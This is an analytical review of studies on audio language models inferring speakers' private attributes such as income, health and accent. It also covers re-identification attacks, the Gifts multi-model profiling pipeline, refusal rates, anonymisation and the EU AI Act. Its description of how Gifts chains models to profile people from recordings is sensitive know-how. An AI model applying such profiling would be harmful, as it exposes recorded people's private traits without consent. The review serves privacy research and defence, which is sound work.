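None of the 13 models in HearSay reached 50% on health, where guessing between "healthy" and "ill" would be right half the time. Refusals account for some of the low scores, but MERaLiON and StepAudio2 never refused and scored only 49.6% and 48.7%. The scores near 48% therefore provide no evidence that the models can detect illness. The clips contain coughs, laughs and sighs, so the scores also don't measure whether models can infer health from speech. In the examples, one model guesses from stereotype, taking a resonant laugh as a sign of health and a low sigh as a sign of illness.

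*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) is a better test of a health-related state. It uses TAME-Pain, a corpus of people who held a hand in near-freezing water, or in warm water for comparison, and rated their pain from 1 to 10. The speakers read neutral sentences aloud, in which only the voice can reveal pain, and also stated their ratings, which reveal it in words. Removing noisy clips left 4,658 recordings of 51 speakers.

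The seven general models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and gpt-realtime. The team counted ratings of 4 or more as pain, and also divided the scale into mild, moderate and severe. The table gives unweighted accuracy in per cent.

| System and material | Pain or no pain | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Seven general models, spoken ratings | 89.1–99.7 | 87.5–99.5 |
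| Seven general models, neutral sentences | 48.1–50.2 | 32.8–33.7 |
| Classifier on 88 acoustic measurements, neutral sentences | 65.7 | 47.1 |
| Best probe on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, neutral sentences | 74.1 | 45.0 |

All the general models interpreted spoken pain ratings correctly, but none detected pain from the voice. Most classified nearly every neutral sentence as "no pain", while gpt-realtime classified 85% of the clips without pain as "pain". Giving the models 20 labelled clips of the same speaker improved accuracy by at most six points.

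The voice contains some information about pain. Louder speech and changes in pitch accompanied higher pain ratings, and a conventional classifier trained on such measurements reached 65.7% for speakers who were not in its training data. The team adjusted the measurements for each speaker's usual voice, an advantage that someone with only one recording would not have. The classifier and the probes were tested on only ten speakers, so their exact scores are uncertain.

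Qwen2.5-Omni's early layers contain more of this information than its later layers, but the model can use the information when it is supplied as text. Adding the acoustic measurements to the prompt improved its accuracy at choosing which of two clips expressed more pain by up to 32 points. Someone with simple audio software could therefore partly make up for a general model's weakness if they had two comparable recordings of the same person.

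Pain from cold water is brief and mild compared with many illnesses, and these results do not apply to diagnosing disease. HearSay offers no usable evidence about how well general models identify diseases.

### Weight and social standing

HearSay classes speakers as underweight, normal weight, overweight or obese. Four of the models scored between 39% and 44%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Their scores would be this similar if about 40% of the speakers had a normal weight and the models usually answered "normal". This explanation also fits the weak evidence that voices reveal body size. In one example, a model inferred obesity from a deep, full voice, but a deep voice mainly indicates that the speaker is a man.

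When classifying speakers into three social classes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-Omni and StepAudio2 all scored between 45% and 47%. They could have scored so similarly because they all tended to answer "middle class". On education, Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored above chance and the other 12 models scored below it.

The labels are another difficulty, because official biographies often list degrees but seldom state a person's income or social class. The human check confirmed that the labels matched the source text, but not that the text was a sound basis for them. Public lecturers are also an unusual group, and practice at public speaking may affect their voices more than their income does.

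A voice may carry clues to social standing through accent, fluency and delivery. To show that a model can use them, a test would have to compare speakers with different incomes reading the same text, and report the model's score with the income labels shuffled among the recordings. HearSay's lecture clips differ in wording, subject and recording conditions as well as speaker income.

### When several attributes identify one person

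Even rough attributes can narrow down who is speaking if an attacker combines them. Rahman and colleagues measured this with 72 speakers for whom they had labels for sex, age group, accent and profession. For each speaker they counted k, the number of people in the group with the same four labels, including the speaker. A speaker with k = 1 has a unique profile. If k = 5, an attacker who picks one of the matching people at random has a one-in-five chance of being right.

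| Share of the 72 speakers | True attributes | Attributes inferred from several clips |
|---|---|---|
| Unique profile (k = 1) | 38.9% | 31.9% |
| Fewer than 5 people with the profile | 65.3% | 68.1% |
| Fewer than 10 people with the profile | 72.2% | 80.6% |

The classifier's mistakes made fewer profiles unique, but they also split some of the larger groups of speakers who shared a profile, so a wrong label doesn't necessarily make a speaker harder to identify.

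The team then simulated an attacker who has one clip of an unknown speaker and many clips of each of the 72 known speakers. The attacker uses the classifiers to infer a profile for everyone, then names the known speaker whose profile matches the unknown speaker's, choosing at random if several match. This identified the right person 33% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a random guess.

When the attacker used the known speakers' true attributes instead of inferred ones, the success rate fell to 28%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's consistent errors. If it labels a Canadian as American in every recording, the wrong nationality still helps match the recordings to each other.

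These percentages apply to a small group of celebrities with varied backgrounds. The four attributes allow 2 × 3 × 29 × 6 = 1,044 profiles, so in a city of a million people each profile would fit about 960 people on average, and common profiles would fit many more. The attributes would help an attacker shorten a list of candidates, but identifying one person in a large population would require other information.

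## An attack built from off-the-shelf models

Rahman and colleagues had to train a classifier for each attribute their simulated attacker wanted, whereas *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attack that requires no training. Its system, Gifts, combines an audio language model with a text-only language model to infer twelve attributes from several recordings of one person. Gifts averaged 86.7 out of 100 on the main test, ten points more than the best audio language model alone. However, the team created each "person" in this test by grouping unrelated recordings, so the score is weak evidence of what can be inferred from a real person's recordings.

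### The assumed attacker

The attacker can use any released model, open or commercial, and knows how to write prompts, choose models and prepare audio. The attack involves no training, so it needs no labelled recordings. The audio might come from hidden microphones, malicious phone apps, deceptive calls, social media or online meetings.

The twelve attributes are age, sex, accent, health, habits, personality, social preferences, social class, income, occupation, education and marital status. The team excluded facts that speakers state outright and focused on what an attacker has to infer. Background sounds also count as evidence, so a correct answer about income may not depend on the voice at all.

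### Plain questions to four models

The team first asked four audio language models simple questions about seven attributes. The table gives the models' scores in per cent. For occupation and habits, a language model graded how similar each answer was to the label.

| Attribute | Test material | Chance | Qwen-Audio | SALMONN-13B | Qwen2-Audio | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Common Voice, 5 age groups | 17.3 | 21.4 | 40.4 | 68.0 | 54.8 |
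| Sex | Common Voice | 49.9 | 54.4 | 90.3 | 98.1 | 82.2 |
| Accent | Common Voice, 23 accents | 4.9 | 34.7 | 36.8 | 39.6 | 30.8 |
| Health | Patients with 6 conditions | 10.9 | 4.3 | 35.2 | 48.8 | 26.5 |
| Personality | RAVDESS, 8 acted emotions | 11.3 | 83.3 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| Occupation | Sounds related to occupations | 3.2 | 33.1 | 36.5 | 34.4 | 28.7 |
| Habits | 10 kinds of household sound | 4.5 | 53.2 | 40.7 | 62.3 | 26.4 |

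Qwen-Audio scored below chance on health and only slightly above it on sex, so Wang and colleagues are not quite right to conclude that all four models did far better than guessing on every attribute.

The last three rows measure something other than the attribute they name. Portraying anger in RAVDESS does not show that an actor has an angry personality, and recognising the sound of a vacuum cleaner reveals little about its owner's habits. The health clips come from three collections that cover different health conditions, so a model could identify a condition from differences between the collections instead of from symptoms. One collection consists of interviews about psychological distress, in which the speakers' words may also reveal the condition.

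Age, sex and accent are better tests, but Qwen2-Audio may have had an advantage on them. According to the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024), the model's transcription results on Common Voice, a public speech corpus, are not zero-shot. Its training therefore included material from this corpus, though not necessarily the speakers' ages or accents. The 68.0% on age is very different from the results in HearSay, where most models did little better than guessing. The result for sex is better supported, because Qwen2-Audio scored 96.0% on what appears to be the same task in *RSA-Bench* (2026), a test of audio models in noisy conditions.

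More elaborate instructions raised Gemini's score from 54.8% to 64.9% on age and from 82.2% to 99.2% on sex, but lowered Qwen2-Audio's score on all seven attributes.

Asking for reasons also lowered Qwen2-Audio's scores by 11 points on age, 13 on accent and 15 on health, while Gemini's scores changed by less than three points. In one example, Qwen2-Audio correctly identified a Scottish accent, but when also asked for reasons, it answered "American" and then listed pronunciation features to match. The reasons came after the answer, so they could not have helped the model choose it.

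The order may matter, because step-by-step reasoning helped the same model in other tests. *EMO-RL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reasoning raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 40% to 51% on MELD and from 52% to 60% on IEMOCAP.

### The conflicting RAVDESS scores

Qwen2-Audio's score of 90.5% on the RAVDESS emotions conflicts with every other result for this model. Jin and colleagues report 50.4% zero-shot. Zhang and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 68 with the best of their five prompts, and only about 88 after fine-tuning it on RAVDESS. Versions that Li and colleagues trained on MELD reached 60% to 74%.

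Several explanations can be ruled out or limited:

- **Training data.** Qwen2-Audio may have trained on RAVDESS, but that would have helped it in all of these studies.
- **Labels.** All the teams used eight emotions. The 11.3% that Wang and colleagues give for chance also fits eight labels, where uniform guessing would score 12.5%.
- **Choice of clips.** Li and colleagues describe RAVDESS as 4,800 recordings of speech and song, and Jin and colleagues follow their test procedure. Wang and colleagues describe speech only. Singing might explain why Jin and colleagues' score is lower than Zhang and colleagues', but the latter also used only speech.
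- **Prompts.** Changing the prompt moved Qwen2-Audio's score by 49 points on another acted corpus. But Jin and colleagues listed the possible emotions in their prompt, whereas the plain questions apparently did not, which should have made the task harder.

Qwen-Audio and SALMONN also scored high in the same experiment, at 83.3% and 89.9%, but they scored only 43.2% and 29.9% on emotion in *AIR-Bench* (2024), which used other recordings. The cause of the high scores is therefore probably something that affected all the models, most likely the scoring method. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but do not explain how they matched free-text answers to the eight labels.

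Lenient matching could raise the score a lot. RAVDESS labels "calm" and "neutral" separately, but they are easy to confuse. In the LISTEN benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash called 59% of calm clips neutral and only 3% calm. These two labels cover 288 of the 1,440 speech clips in RAVDESS, so accepting either word for both would add at most 20 percentage points. That would lift a score of 50% to at most 70%, so reaching 90.5% would take more generous scoring, such as accepting any answer that mentions the right emotion among several.

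Only checking the models' original answers could settle the question. Until then, the range from 50 to 68 is a better guide to how well Qwen2-Audio recognises these emotions zero-shot. The same scoring procedure may also have inflated the results for accent and health, where the models had to name one of many categories.

### How Gifts combines two models

Gifts divides the work because an audio language model has access to the sound but reasons poorly, while a text model reasons better but receives only transcripts and descriptions. In the main version, Gemini 1.5 Pro analyses the recordings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, does the reasoning. The system works in four stages:

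1. **Guidance.** The text model reads a transcript and a description of the sounds, then advises the audio model on which clues to consider.
2. **Inference.** The audio model guesses the attribute from the recording.
3. **Checking.** The text model asks the audio model short questions about clues that would support the guess. If the answers make the guess implausible, the audio model makes a second one and the text model chooses between them.
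4. **Combination.** The text model weighs the results from all the person's clips and gives a final answer.

Short questions suit the audio model because its long answers tend to contain errors. Removing the questions lowered the average score from 86.7 to 79.5, the largest drop from removing any part. The score fell to 82.3 without guidance, to 80.1 without the text model's judgement of the guesses, and also to 80.1 with a simpler way of combining clips.

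The extra checks can also reduce accuracy when only some of them are used. Gemini alone and the full system both identified every speaker's sex correctly, but each reduced version scored only 91 to 93.

The table compares Gifts with its two main components on the composite profiles. Claude received transcripts and descriptions instead of the audio. All scores run from 0 to 100, but most allow partial credit, so they are not percentages of correct answers. The last two columns show Gifts under the two defences discussed below.

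| Attribute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gifts | Gifts, misleading examples | Gifts, jamming noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 79.5 | 88.1 | 92.3 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| Sex | 73.4 | 100 | 100 | 73.1 | 61.7 |
| Accent | 23.4 | 74.7 | 78.8 | 43.5 | 34.2 |
| Health | 45.4 | 78.6 | 97.8 | 39.6 | 36.6 |
| Habits | 72.1 | 65.6 | 76.6 | 56.6 | 44.0 |
| Personality | 67.3 | 66.5 | 74.7 | 50.2 | 32.0 |
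| Social preferences | 69.6 | 64.9 | 78.7 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Social class | 81.9 | 80.6 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 59.2 |
| Income | 83.5 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 62.9 | 57.8 |
| Occupation | 76.9 | 74.3 | 82.9 | 50.6 | 23.2 |
| Education | 82.7 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Marital status | 79.1 | 66.0 | 95.7 | 52.2 | 44.9 |
| Average | 69.6 | 76.9 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 46.2 |

Across the composite profiles and a second test with television characters, Gifts beat audio-only systems by 9.8 to 40.7 points and text-only systems by 15.5 to 23.5. It beat simpler combinations of an audio model and a text model by 4.4 to 27.8 points, so its elaborate procedure added little over the best of them.

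The attack does not depend on particular models. Nine pairings of three audio models with three text models averaged between 81.1 and 86.5. The pairing of SALMONN-13B and Qwen2.5-14B, both of which anyone can download, reached 85.2.

### Profiles made from stereotypes

The test data, called AP2, have two parts. The first contains 80 composite profiles with at least six clips each. The team started with Common Voice speakers whose age, sex and accent were known, and added recordings from patients to cover health. For the remaining attributes, three experts searched public sound collections for clips of behaviour, dialogue and activities typical of each attribute value. The team then assigned these clips to speakers at random and used voice conversion, splicing and mixing to make each set sound like one person.

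This procedure protects privacy, since no profile describes a real person, but it also makes the labels for attributes such as income circular. If the experts consider a certain scene typical of a wealthy person, the profile with that scene is labelled "high income", and a model that makes the same association gets the answer right. Because the assignment is random, the speaker's own voice cannot reveal income. The 87.5 for income therefore measures how well Gifts matches the experts' assumptions about which sounds indicate wealth.

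The second part contains 40 characters from six American television series, with at least 12 clips each. The series premiered after September 2024, so most of the models could not have seen discussions of them in training. Three experts watched every episode and consulted publicity and online forums before labelling the characters. These profiles are more coherent than the composites, but writers and actors deliberately signal a character's class, job and temperament, and real people signal theirs less reliably.

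Partial credit raises the scores further. Age has seven ordered groups and income five. The results on individual profiles imply that an answer d steps away from the right one, on a scale with n groups, scores

100 × (1 − d / n)

An attacker who always answers "middle income" is never more than two steps off, and so scores at least 60 without listening. If the five levels were equally common, the average would be 76. If the speakers were spread evenly from their twenties to their sixties, always answering "forties" would score 83 on age. Gifts scored 92.3 on age and 87.5 on income, so under these assumptions it beat the constant answers by only about 9 points on age and 11.5 on income.

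For health, half the credit is for severity, a quarter for distinguishing physical from mental illness, and a quarter for the exact condition. For accent, personality, occupation and two other attributes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored how similar each answer was to the label. This model is closely related to the text model inside Gifts, and the two may have learned similar associations, for example about what introverts are like.

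Wang and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were wrong about a person's class or income, their answer was too high more than 90% of the time.

### People and ready-made classifiers

Wang and colleagues also asked 50 people to profile three of the composites. The participants averaged 67.3 and took 35 minutes, while Gifts averaged 89.8 and took 8 minutes. They did as well as Gifts on sex, and reached 88.2 on age and 85.3 on income. They did much worse on accent (30.7, against 66.7), but none was a native speaker of English. With only three profiles, a single wrong answer about marital status lowers the score for that trait by 33 points, so the comparison is far too small to show that Gifts is better than people in general.

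A comparison with trained classifiers is more relevant to an attacker. The team downloaded existing networks that infer age and sex, accent, and emotion, and tested them on speech from two of the television series.

| Attribute | Ready-made classifiers | Gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 87.4 | 92.5 |
| Sex | 100 | 100 |
| Accent | 90.9 | 98.5 |
| Personality | 22.7 | 62.8 |

The classifiers come close to Gifts on everything a voice is known to convey, and the attacker does not have to train them either. The gap on personality is large, but the comparison is unfair because the team used GPT-4o to translate an emotion classifier's output into personality traits. Both systems may score high on accent because many characters in American series have American accents.

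Gifts therefore adds little for age, sex and accent. Its advantage is in attributes that depend on the conversation and the setting. These attributes have no ready-made classifiers, and their labels are also the weakest.

### Two defences

In the first defence, the company running the model adds ten profiles to the model's input, with their attributes shuffled so that the recordings and labels no longer match. These examples lowered Gifts' average on the composite profiles from 86.7 to 58.3, and it scored 56.1 on the television characters. An attacker who runs a downloaded model can leave the examples out, and the SALMONN pairing shows that downloaded models are good enough for this test. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the examples make a model worse at legitimate tasks.

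The second defence adds noise to the recording. This noise is built from the vowels and consonants of the speaker's own words and is harder to filter out than ordinary noise. For clips without speech, the defence adds white noise. Gifts' average fell to 46.2 on the composites and 43.8 on the television characters.

That does not mean that half of the private information survived. With the noise, Gifts scored 57.8 on income, while an attacker who ignored the recording and always answered "middle income" would score at least 60.

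The noise has to be strong to work. In *RSA-Bench*, the two lowest levels of added noise reduced Qwen2-Audio's accuracy at identifying a speaker's sex by less than one point. Noise strong enough to stop the models also keeps people from understanding the speech. Such noise could help someone who fears a hidden microphone, but it is useless for a podcast or voice message. The team did not test either defence against an attacker who knows about it and tries to remove it.

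### Tests of newer models

HearSay included newer models, and its results were much less alarming. Its open models averaged 26% on income, while Gifts scored 87.5. Much of this difference comes from the tests, because HearSay gave no partial credit, did not list the possible answers, and used lectures by real people instead of scenes chosen to suggest an income.

The health results differ just as sharply. Gifts scored 97.8 on composites that include recordings of patients, while newer models could not detect pain from the voice in the cold-water experiment. Pain and chronic disease affect the voice differently, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the 97.8 as evidence of diagnostic ability.

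Newer models still have the weakness that Gifts tries to work around. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only the audio of LISTEN's neutral sentences, recognised 12% of the happy clips and 5% of the disgusted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro made much better use of the voice in tests by Peng and colleagues, so a version of Gifts built on it might infer more than the original, but none of these later studies tested that combination. A convincing test would need real people who had confirmed their own age, health and income, with several recordings of each person.

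## Refusals, voice anonymisation and law

Gifts works only if its models answer questions about a speaker and the recording preserves that speaker's voice. Models sometimes refuse, software can disguise a voice, and some laws forbid this kind of inference. Refusals mostly hinder users of OpenAI's hosted models, anonymisation mostly hinders attackers who have not adapted to it, and Europe's strictest rules on emotion recognition apply to employers and schools.

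### OpenAI's rules on voices

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) defines an "ungrounded inference" as a conclusion about a speaker that the audio alone could not support. Its examples are race, occupation, socioeconomic status, religious and political views, personality, intelligence, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse questions about these. For traits that audio could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality, it trained the model to give a hedged answer, for example that the speaker sounds British.

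In OpenAI's own tests, an early version of GPT-4o handled such questions correctly 60% of the time and the released version 84%. Each figure covers both kinds of question, so neither shows how often the model answered when it should have refused.

A separate rule requires GPT-4o to refuse to identify anyone from their voice alone, and the released version refused in 98% of test cases. It may still name a speaker if the spoken words reveal who it is, or name the author of a famous quotation.

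Neither list of traits includes emotion, age or health. The lists also differ somewhat from the evidence on what voices reveal. OpenAI places nationality among the traits that can plausibly be inferred from audio, whereas Feng and colleagues argue that speech alone does not reveal it reliably.

OpenAI's later documents are less specific. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the company opposes mass surveillance and commits itself to protecting people's privacy "in their interactions with AI", which may not cover a stranger whose recording somebody else uploads. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models that OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in July 2026. Testers tried to make these models identify speakers and sensitive traits, but the document gives neither a rule nor a refusal rate for traits. It is therefore unclear whether the 2024 rules still apply in full.

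### How often models refuse

HearSay, the benchmark of lecture recordings and other clips, also measured how often each model refused to answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that Wang and colleagues counted as refused.

| Attribute | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average of 9 open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 63.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Accent | 54.4 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 0.1 |
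| Age | 25.9 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Social class | 49.3 | 5.1 | 16.3 | 4.9 |
| Income | 94.2 | 46.3 | 61.1 | 20.1 |
| Education | 65.0 | 29.2 | 20.7 | 5.3 |
| Weight | 100.0 | 0.8 | 43.8 | 11.5 |
| Health | 20.2 | 1.2 | 13.2 | 10.2 |

Most of the open models almost never refused. MiniCPM-o-2.6 and Qwen-Omni-Turbo accounted for nearly all the refusals on income, and the other seven had an average refusal rate of 3%. MiniCPM-o-2.6 alone produced most of the refusals on health.

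Google's models answered most questions about sex, accent and age but were more cautious about income and education. This suggests that Google's training discourages some inferences about social standing, though it doesn't show what rule, if any, the company applied.

GPT-4o-Audio refused far more often, but its refusals matched OpenAI's policy only loosely. It refused 94% of questions about income and 49% of those about social class, although both concern socioeconomic status. It also refused more than half of the questions about accent, which it should answer with a hedge under the policy.

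Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring. The automated judge counted "I cannot determine" as a refusal, so the refusal rates include admissions of uncertainty. It is also unclear which OpenAI model was tested, because the results are labelled GPT-4o-Audio but the paper's list of models has the smaller GPT-4o-mini-audio.

A model may refuse to classify speakers for reasons unrelated to privacy. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)*, two GPT-4o audio models refused to classify speakers by sex, replying that they could not perform speaker classification. They also declined to classify everyday sounds, again citing a lack of ability. OpenAI's models may therefore have learned to avoid classifying audio in general.

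*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of privacy risk. In 600 synthetic dialogues, a speaker mentioned something private, such as a bank account number, and the researchers tried to get the model to reveal it. In another 300 recordings, made from public speech clips with added background sound, they asked the model about traits the speaker had not stated, such as age and ethnicity. The table gives refusal rates in per cent, with and without an added instruction to protect privacy.

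| Model | Spoken secrets | Spoken secrets, with instruction | Inferred traits | Inferred traits, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 92.0 | 99.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 100.0 | 100.0 | 14.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.5 | 94.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| SALMONN | 57.5 | 96.8 | 48.3 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Average of 14 models | 30.0 | 63.8 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

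OpenAI's models protected almost every spoken secret but answered most questions about speakers' traits. Li and colleagues suggest that models may not treat information inferred from a voice as private.

SALMONN, an older open model, refused most often on traits, but probably not because of privacy training. Its refusal rate hardly changed with the instruction. In a separate safety test, the team warns that open models often fail to recognise the audio, which can make them look safer than they are.

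GPT-4o Audio's 6.7% in AudioTrust is much lower than its rates in HearSay, even for age. AudioTrust gave its top score only to refusals on privacy grounds, whereas HearSay also counted statements of uncertainty, and the two used different prompts. A refusal rate therefore depends on the questions and the scoring rule as well as the model. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also found GPT-4o's refusals unreliable.

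### Telling a model to protect privacy

A company that offers an audio language model as a service can add its own instructions to every request. Wang and colleagues tested a short instruction to avoid "speculative inferences" about sensitive attributes unless the task requires them, using six of the models that had refused least or only selectively. The table gives average refusal rates in per cent.

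| Attribute | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 27.8 | 99.9 |
| Education | 5.2 | 58.0 |
| Social class | 7.2 | 55.2 |
| Weight | 17.1 | 54.4 |
| Health | 15.0 | 43.7 |
| Age | 1.2 | 31.6 |
| Accent | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| Sex | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The figure for weight with the note is recalculated from the six models' individual rates. Wang and colleagues report 37.7%, the figure you get by counting one model's 100% as zero.

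The note stopped almost every answer about income but almost none about sex, the attribute the models infer best. The word "speculative" may explain the difference, because a model can identify the sex of a speaker with a typical male voice with little doubt, but can only guess at the speaker's income. The note therefore works best where the models' answers are least reliable.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. With the note, Kimi-Audio refused 98% of the questions about age, while Qwen3-Omni-Flash refused fewer than 1%. MERaLiON refused nearly every question about income but none about weight, health or social class. A service provider would have to test the instruction on its own model and for each attribute.

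The note may not be the only cause of the increase. The original prompt told the model to act as a forensic profiler and give its best inference, while the published template for the defence describes a helpful assistant. This milder wording may also have made refusals more likely.

An instruction of this kind can restrict customers of a hosted service, who can't remove it, but not people who run a downloaded model, because they write the instructions themselves. Trained classifiers restrict users even less, since they have no refusal mechanism.

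### How anonymisation changes a voice

A speaker, or an organisation that publishes recordings, can instead alter the voice before anyone else receives the audio. Voice conversion does this by keeping the words and replacing the voice. Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *VoxGuard*, tested a system called ASR-BN, which works as follows:

1. A speech-recognition network converts the recording into a coarse sequence of codes that represent the speech sounds.
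2. The software measures how the pitch rises and falls.
3. A synthesiser generates new speech from the codes, the pitch and a vector that describes a different person's voice.

The coarse codes drop much of the detail that distinguishes one speaker from another, and the vector supplies a new voice. But accent affects which speech sounds a person produces, so it may remain in the codes, and the pitch may still carry signs of the speaker's sex.

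Researchers usually judge voice anonymisation systems by how well an attacker can match an anonymised clip to other recordings of the same speaker. The standard measure is the equal error rate, which is the attacker's error rate at the setting where they wrongly accept strangers as often as they wrongly reject the right speaker. A rate of 50% means the attacker is guessing.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues object that this average hides the attacker's most confident matches. They simulated an attacker who has the anonymiser, trains on anonymised speech and holds 30 recordings of each known speaker. The equal error rate was similar whether the attacker averaged the 30 recordings (36.3%) or used only the closest match (35.1%). But with a limit of one false alarm per 10,000 comparisons, averaging found 0.2% of the true matches, while using the closest match found 18.8%.

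With 200 recordings per speaker, the closest-match method found 52.8% under the same limit. If the attacker compared a clip with the right speaker and 10,000 strangers, they would flag one stranger on average and the right speaker about half the time. About one in three flags would therefore be correct. Anonymisation at this level makes identification less certain but does not prevent it, especially for people with many public recordings.

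### Which attributes survive

Rahman and colleagues applied their attribute classifiers to speech from four baseline anonymisers in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition. McAdams is a simple method that shifts the formants. STTTS transcribes the speech and synthesises it again with similar intonation, and NAC uses a language model trained on compressed audio. VoxGuard also tested the fourth system, ASR-BN. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on single clips in per cent.

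| Attribute | Random answer | Original speech | McAdams | STTTS | NAC | ASR-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 55 | 99 | 80 | 47 | 67 | 53 |
| Age | 71 | 76 | 56 | 31 | 65 | 36 |
| Accent (nationality) | 39 | 64 | 52 | 38 | 38 | 49 |
| Profession | 42 | 53 | 57 | 26 | 38 | 39 |

The first two columns cover 118 speakers and the others 72 of them, so small differences between the columns mean little. The sex classifier did no better than chance on speech anonymised with STTTS or ASR-BN. Age accuracy fell below chance under every anonymiser, which suggests that the altered voices often sound older or younger than the speakers. Accent accuracy under ASR-BN stayed ten points above chance, but a classifier that always named a very common nationality could get the same score.

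These results depend on the attacker being weak. Rahman and colleagues trained the classifiers only on original speech, and their attacker has no access to the anonymiser. An attacker with access could anonymise labelled recordings and train a new classifier on the anonymised speech.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues used existing networks to extract accent and sex vectors from speech anonymised with ASR-BN, then trained a simple classifier on those vectors. They report that the classifier identified sex and three broad accent groups almost perfectly, although they give no table of scores. Comparing the vectors by similarity, without training a classifier, worked no better than chance. Rahman and colleagues' classifiers identified sex correctly only 53% of the time on speech from the same anonymiser, so the attacker's training seems to matter more than the choice of anonymiser.

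The near-perfect result may instead reflect how Tsaprazlis and colleagues chose the replacement voices, which they selected by sex and accent. If they replaced women's voices with other women's voices, the classifier could identify the sex of the replacement without detecting anything about the original speaker. A test with randomly chosen replacements would settle this. VoxGuard did not test age, so no result shows whether an attacker who trains on anonymised speech can also infer age.

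Inaccurate labels can still help identify someone. In the identification test with 72 speakers, an attacker using inferred profiles succeeded 33% of the time. Anonymising the unknown clip lowered this to between 18% and 29%, still far above chance.

Another set of results from this test is hard to believe. When the attacker compared the anonymised clip with the known speakers' true attributes, the reported success rate rose from 28% to 38% for STTTS and 42% for ASR-BN. A match requires all four inferred attributes to be right, but the classifier got only 26% of professions right under STTTS and 36% of ages right under ASR-BN, so neither success rate should be possible. Rahman and colleagues may have excluded clips whose profile matched nobody, which would also make the other success rates too high.

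Anonymisation protects emotion least. Rahman and colleagues note that the designers of the 2024 challenge systems tried to preserve emotion so that anonymised speech would remain useful for research and other purposes. The systems also keep the words, which give general models much of their information about mood.

Anonymisation suits an organisation that wants to share recordings for research. It also leaves speech intelligible, unlike the noise that defeated Gifts. But it can't protect recordings that are already public, and a podcast host or someone leaving a voice message usually wants listeners to recognise them.

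### The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and school

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition by where it is used as well as by technique. Article 5(1)(f), as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* page, bans selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

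Call centres show how narrow the ban is. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices* lists a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition as an example of a banned use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of Article 5, place a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice outside the ban, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

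Customers and employees speak on the same call, so a company that scores customers' emotions has to keep its employees' voices out of the analysis. Hume suggests asking how patient an agent sounds, which could be illegal in a European call centre if patience counts as an emotion.

The ban covers only inference from biometric data, such as a voice, and the guidelines exclude systems that infer emotions from written text. An employer who transcribed calls and analysed only the transcripts might therefore escape the ban, even though the words often reveal the speaker's mood. An audio language model receives the voice as well as the words, so it would be difficult to prove that a particular answer came only from the words.

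The ban also does not cover pain or fatigue, which the guidelines treat as physical states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* adds that the ban does not seem to cover inferring a person's intentions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes them.

### Other traits and the delayed duties

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban applies in any setting, with exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired data and for some law enforcement. Age, sex, accent, health and income are not on the list, but a company that uses accent to guess a speaker's ethnicity could fall under the ban on inferring race.

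The Act still regulates much of what Article 5 permits. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it treats emotion recognition outside the ban as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Annex III also classes biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes as high-risk, and this probably includes sorting people by sex or age.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable shortly before then. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the Act's transparency duties kept their original date of 2 August 2026. One of these duties, in Article 50, requires organisations to tell people when they use emotion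 recognition or biometric categorisation on them, with an exception for criminal investigations.

| Use of a person's voice | Position under the AI Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An employer or school infers emotion | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| A company infers a customer's emotion | Allowed with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| A company infers race or political opinions | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
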